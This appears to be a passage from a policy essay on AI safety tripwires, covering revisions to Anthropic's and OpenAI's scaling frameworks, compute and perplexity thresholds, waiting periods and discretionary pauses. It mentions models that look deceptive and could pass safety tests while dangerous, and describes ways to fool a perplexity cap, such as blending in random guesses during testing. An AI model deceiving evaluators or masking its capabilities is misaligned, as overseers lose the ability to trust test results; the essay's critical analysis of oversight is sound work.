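Releases labeled "experimental" or "limited" raise the same problem. The closest documented case is the dispute over whether giving Anthropic's partners access to Mythos Preview counted as public deployment. A limited release can reasonably face weaker requirements, since fewer people can misuse the model. But a developer can widen access a few companies at a time without any single step clearly making the release public.

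### Lines that move

A tripwire can also weaken over several years without anyone gaming it at any one moment. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for ASL-3 safeguards once a model could do more than half of a class of tasks. These tasks take an expert two to eight hours and might be early steps towards a model surviving and copying itself unaided. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" because it had come to believe that abilities at that level didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards. Reaching the checkpoint led to more testing and faster preparation but no longer triggered the safeguards automatically.

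Anthropic also promised in 2023 to define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not publicly define ASL-4. Two months before that release, Anthropic had dropped its promise to prepare each level's tests in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". But it had described the abilities that would require more than ASL-3. Whether it kept the original promise in substance depends on whether defining a level means stating when it begins or what it requires.

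In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category under its framework because persuasion didn't meet the criteria for inclusion, which it had set out in the same revision. The criteria sensibly require, among other things, that a harm be plausible, measurable and severe. But a company that writes the criteria and the list of categories together can adjust either one to fit the other.

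Each of these changes came with a reason, but together they can take a company well past the point where it would once have stopped. One proposed correction is a "retroactive if-then commitment", in which developers adopt the protections they would have demanded if they had written their tripwires several years ago. In 2020, for example, someone might well have called for a pause once AI systems showed what looked like deception, and models have since done that. Supporters think it doesn't matter much whether the behaviour was really deceptive, since the time to pause is when a system looks potentially dangerous.

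The best reply is that people who set the early thresholds had to guess which abilities would arrive together, and some guesses were wrong. Anthropic described its autonomy threshold as an attempt to have "some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours on mostly software tasks, might well have crossed that 2023 threshold, yet METR judged the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research to be very low. Anyone who writes a hypothetical 2020 commitment today also knows which thresholds models have since crossed, so the thresholds companies published at the time are a fairer test.

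But the reply justifies moving a threshold only if somebody has since learned that the original worry was mistaken. People worried about deception because a deceptive model could pass safety tests while remaining dangerous, and that reason is as good now as it was in 2020. If companies have simply become used to such behaviour, that doesn't justify a higher threshold. A developer could show which has happened by recording its reason for each threshold and, if it later moves the threshold, publishing the evidence against that reason. Anthropic's changelog gives the company's new view of the autonomy threshold, but not the evidence that led to the change.

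### Telling gaming from learning

A developer that never revised its policy would be stuck with rules it knew to be wrong, so a revision alone is not evidence of gaming. Its timing, its direction, the people who approved it and the treatment of any model then awaiting a decision are more informative. Here they are applied to the May 2025 change in Anthropic's security standard:

| | Suggests learning | Suggests gaming | The May 2025 change |
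|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | No model is waiting | The rule is about to apply | Eight days before the release of Opus 4 |
| Direction | Revisions tighten as well as loosen | Nearly all revisions loosen | Looser, but Anthropic had added a weapons threshold in March |
| Approval | Someone with no stake in the release | The people who want the release | The policy required board approval after consulting the Trust |
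| Pending model | Judged under both wordings | Judged only under the new one | No published result under the old wording |

The timing looks bad, especially since Anthropic had already been working on these protections in October 2024. The direction of the change is less clear, because Anthropic loosened the standard but also applied it to Opus 4 before knowing for sure that the model needed it. Board approval doesn't settle much, because a delay would have hurt the company the directors oversee, and the Trust only had to be consulted.

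Most importantly, Anthropic didn't say whether it met the old standard. It may have met it all along, perhaps with temporary measures too burdensome to keep up, or it may have changed the standard because it was about to miss it. Outsiders can't tell which, though the company could have told them in one sentence. The evidence justifies suspicion but doesn't show that Anthropic gamed the rule. OpenAI handled this better with Astra, judging it against the existing Critical threshold even while rewriting its framework.

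### What would make gaming harder

Publishing a redline, a copy of the policy with every change marked, is the easiest remedy. Critics noticed the amended footnote of May 2025 within days. But Anthropic's policy page lists no redline for versions 2.0 or 3.0, its two largest rewrites. For a complete rewrite, where a redline would be hard to read, a list of every dropped commitment would be clearer. Readers also have to look at the changes themselves, not just the company's description. On its web page, Anthropic calls the April 2026 rewording of the research threshold minor, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes".

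Hidden tests deal with Goodhart's law more directly. If engineers never see the questions, they can't train a filter or a model on them. Someone outside the team has to supply the questions, and each use risks exposing them because they pass through the developer's computers. Secrecy also makes it harder for the developer to point out a faulty question. OpenAI got some of the same benefit by testing Astra on browser flaws too recent to have been in its training data. Even with hidden tests, the company still decides what the score means.

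Outside testers can challenge the interpretation as well as the score. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work on site, under rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Their stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so their work should help expose weak safeguard tests, but it doesn't obviously give them a say in whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also plans to involve outside organisations in rewriting its framework, which could make it harder to loosen a rule unnoticed. Anthropic excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its risk reports, and since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve its choice of reviewer.

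A delay before loosened rules take effect would work best against last-minute changes. With a 90-day delay, the May 2025 amendment would have applied from 12 August, and Anthropic would have had to release Opus 4 under the old standard, postpone it, or openly make an exception. Anthropic has instead slightly loosened its commitment to advance notice. In 2024 it promised to publish changes before they took effect, and it now promises to publish them "prior to or on" the effective date.

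A delay would also keep mistaken rules in force for three months, and people would argue about whether a given change was a loosening. A developer could avoid that argument by applying both versions during the 90 days and following the stricter one. More seriously, a delay would give companies a reason to write vague rules, because a company can reinterpret a word like "significantly" overnight without amending anything. To prevent that, the delay would have to cover changes of interpretation too, and companies would have to publish their interpretations so that outsiders could notice changes.

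## Simpler triggers and other substitutes for judgment

Because companies can reinterpret terms like "significantly", lawmakers, developers and their critics have looked for triggers that avoid such terms. In some cases they have abandoned fixed triggers altogether.

### Counting computing operations

The European Union's AI Act counts the operations that computers perform in training a model. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard it against theft. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token of text for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens therefore takes

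6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is just over the European line. The American figure is ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York use the same number to define which models their laws cover.

A developer can calculate this total before training starts, and two auditors with the same records should get nearly the same answer, though they may disagree about what to include. For example, the preamble to the EU law counts computation used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, so a developer near the threshold has to decide how much of the computation used by its other models belongs in the total.

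The larger judgment comes after a model's training compute is counted, when officials decide contested cases. A developer whose model exceeds the EU's compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission decides whether to accept this argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it considers the model's capabilities equivalent.

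Compute is also a worse guide to danger than it used to be. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress. After three years, a developer can match a model trained with 10^25 operations using only about 4 × 10^23, far below either threshold. Developers have also made models much more capable through reasoning and other training that follows the initial, compute-heavy stage. A specialised model may need little compute to be dangerous, which is why Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

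These faults matter less when the response takes little effort. If crossing the line means more testing and paperwork, a false alarm wastes some staff time, but the same number would be a poor reason to halt a project.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for such research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by roughly a year. Independent auditors would verify the figures. But the auditors would have to decide which research improves capabilities, and some projects, such as teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, make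 it both safer and more useful.

### What stock exchanges learned about numerical halts

Stock exchanges have much more experience with numerical tripwires, which let them halt trading without deciding whether investors are panicking. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 percent, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 percent. The 15-minute halts don't apply late in the afternoon.

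China introduced a similar rule on 4 January 2016, with a 15-minute halt at 5 percent and a closure for the day at 7 percent. The market hit both limits that afternoon. On 7 January it hit both again, after about 15 minutes of trading, and the authorities suspended the rule that night.

One suspected cause is a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being locked in, which brings the halt closer. When trading resumed after the first halts, the Chinese index took about six minutes to fall from 5 to 7 percent on 4 January and about two on 7 January. Bad news could also explain these rapid falls, and China's regulator said the rule was not the main cause of the falls, though it acknowledged a magnet effect. In the United States, by contrast, the 7 percent halt fired four times in March 2020 and the index never went on to reach 13 percent. An industry working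 group that reviewed those halts found no significant rush towards the limit.

The difference may lie partly in the limits chosen. China's limits left only two percentage points between the fall that briefly paused trading and the fall that closed the market, though falls of 5 percent had not been rare the previous summer. Someone had to choose those limits and chose badly, but the rule failed so visibly that the authorities could drop it within four trading days. A badly placed threshold for AI could stay in force for years before anyone had comparable evidence against it.

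AI developers could also rush to train before a limit takes effect. A company that expects a cap on training in January has a reason to start its largest run in December.

### Waiting for a fixed time

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a speed limit on AI that improves AI, a rule that depends mainly on the calendar. It is one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he describes a spectrum. At one end, companies use models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human involvement, and that model would build the next. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to reach that end.

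Anthropic's repeated rewording of its automated-research threshold shows how much trouble it has had defining a point on this spectrum. A waiting period avoids some of that difficulty. After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

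Anyone with the company's records can check the count to 60, but whether the count begins still depends on the word "significantly". A developer that improved its model in ten small steps could say that none of them qualified. People could also disagree about when training ended, since developers often go on adjusting a model for months.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's commitment not to use a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities until 14 days after training it. Work on safety and security is exempt, so an engineer could use the new model on day three to repair a fault in the company's monitoring software. If the same fault had been slowing training runs, the repair would speed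 those up too, and whether the rule allowed it would depend on the engineer's aim.

Two groups have estimated how much time such waits would gain:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

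The delays are short because only the newest model has to wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. They contrast these short delays with Amodei's earlier remark that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The two estimates are not fully independent, since both rest on the AI Futures Project's modelling, and Lifland calls his own figures highly uncertain. He also assumes, generously, that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement.

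Häggström wrote that the inadequacy of the 14-day offer nearly left him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would delay that by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

A stricter rule based on dates could remove the capability test, so no one would have to compare one model's abilities with another's. As such a rule, Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests either a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research or a six-month wait for all models. Inspectors would still have to decide what counts as AI research and whether a heavily updated old model is a new one.

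### A shared measure of progress

OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which reflects the models themselves more closely than a date or a count of operations does. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the score depends on the probability it assigned to the one that actually came next. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4 to the correct tokens in a four-token passage. Their product is 0.04, and the fourth root of that is about 0.447, the model's typical probability for the correct token. Perplexity is the inverse, 1 / 0.447, or about 2.24, which is the same uncertainty as a choice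 among 2.24 equally likely options. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, which for the example is about 0.80. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), the company measures it on its own internal source code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the published scores. The last two columns of the table convert them, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual:

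| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability for the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | About 50% |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and a model that could do new mathematics, and nothing in the score indicates that this ability would appear at 0.76. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Anyone who sets a limit at 0.70 is therefore guessing what a model with that score could do.

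The measure is a good candidate to replace compute because it improves when algorithms become more efficient as well as when training runs get bigger. A METR researcher, speaking personally, called it directionally much better for this reason, and Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it a natural measure to build limits around. thezvi agrees that it is useful but objects that it covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but had similar scores, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and reasoning. A tripwire set just below GPT-4's score could have gone untriggered for most of that period.

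In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models and an index that combines their benchmark results. Among models with the same perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models overall, a ratio of 52 percent (95 percent interval, 35 to 75). If the pattern holds for the leading companies, a cap could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since a cap would push companies to put more effort into the kinds of training it doesn't cover.

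A cap would also give developers a reason to make their models look worse at prediction. Ivanov's extreme example is a capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. A less obvious trick would be to blend a model's predictions with random guesses. A blend with 8 percent random guesses would raise a log-perplexity of 0.68 to about 0.76, and the developer could remove the guesses after the test. Auditors with full access to the model should catch something that crude, but they might miss subtler versions.

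Comparing scores across companies is even harder, because a score depends on the test text and on how the model divides text into tokens. Ivanov corrected for differences in tokens and got similar results on code and web pages, so the choice of text may matter less than critics feared. A shared limit would still require someone outside the companies to supply text that none of them had trained on.

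On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* took the idea further, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each of a series of thresholds. Perplexity and other tests would determine when a model had reached one. The first safety check would concern how well people can monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, notes that OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a published measure would make it harder to hide that a model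 was approaching a threshold. But a company could agree on the score and still argue about whether its safeguards were "sufficient".

### An argument instead of a line

Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February, when it dropped the series of safety levels, each with its own required safeguards, from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Besides the "zone of ambiguity" in its test results, Anthropic cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the higher levels alone. It pointed to a report by the research organisation RAND, which had found security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

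Anthropic has replaced the ladder with a risk report, published every three to six months, which explains how its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together and how much risk remains. It also publishes recommendations for the whole industry and a roadmap of goals for itself, which it grades but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal is to develop a way of attacking its own systems that "surpasses" the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, and Anthropic will decide whether it has met that goal.

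A written argument can use all the evidence, including evidence that can't be reduced to a score, and readers can see which steps are weak. But Anthropic's own account contains a good argument for binding lines. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, including the classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, because it needed them to comply. It hopes the roadmap will do the same, but missing a self-graded goal hurts a company much less than being unable to release a model.

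Williams and Freund compared the three choices they thought Anthropic had. It could have left its promise to pause in place and honoured it, but then it would have fallen behind. It could have left the promise in place and used the exception for reckless competitors, but this would have tempted it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they preferred. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the exception had always made the promise conditional. Still, many people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them.

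They also thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals or board approval for models above a certain capability, without giving up much. By Anthropic's own reasoning, they added, a company that thinks it can't act alone should push harder for regulation. They also worried that competitors would copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

Westover is more sceptical of safety arguments in general. He criticises a stricter scheme than Anthropic's, in which a company must halt if outside auditors find its argument unconvincing. He contends that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies could continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval.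 Auditors might also treat one company more leniently than another. The first part of this criticism applies more strongly to Anthropic's risk reports, because an unconvincing report doesn't oblige the company to stop.

Westover prefers blunt limits, partly because waiting for proof of danger may leave too little time to stop. He compares waiting to braking only at the edge of a cliff. He concedes that a scheme based on safety arguments could also pause for too long. A blunt limit has the same fault, because it would stop harmless research along with the dangerous kind.

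His colleague Lifland accepts that officials who can block models will have to make contested judgment calls, given the state of the science. He would give them the power anyway, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

### Stopping without a trigger

A developer can also stop without a rule that requires it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. No test result had crossed a threshold either, so there was no finding to dispute.

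Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, the pause will last until the company's misuse classifiers improve, and Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

Neither pause has a measurable condition for ending. Amodei said he could extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. For the classifiers, "improve" could mean catching more attacks, blocking fewer harmless requests, or both. If Anthropic resumes in January, critics will have no stated standard for showing that it resumed too early.

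In a post the same day, OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its strongest models while it improved safety and security, and that this had hurt its competitive position. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* gives no dates or conditions for resuming, so OpenAI may have been referring to its summer pauses rather than a new one.

The best argument for such discretionary pauses is that they are credible. Westover argues that others have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop once things become dangerous, whereas one that gives up something significant now shows that it is serious. It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Parekh notes Amodei's point that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares, which had been trading publicly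 for less than two weeks, rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

The delay alone may not improve safety much. Lifland's modelling suggests that the training pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure excludes whatever the company achieves with the extra time, such as making its models harder to steal.

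Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is also a tripwire, but it triggers when Anthropic, the company that would have to stop, changes its mind.
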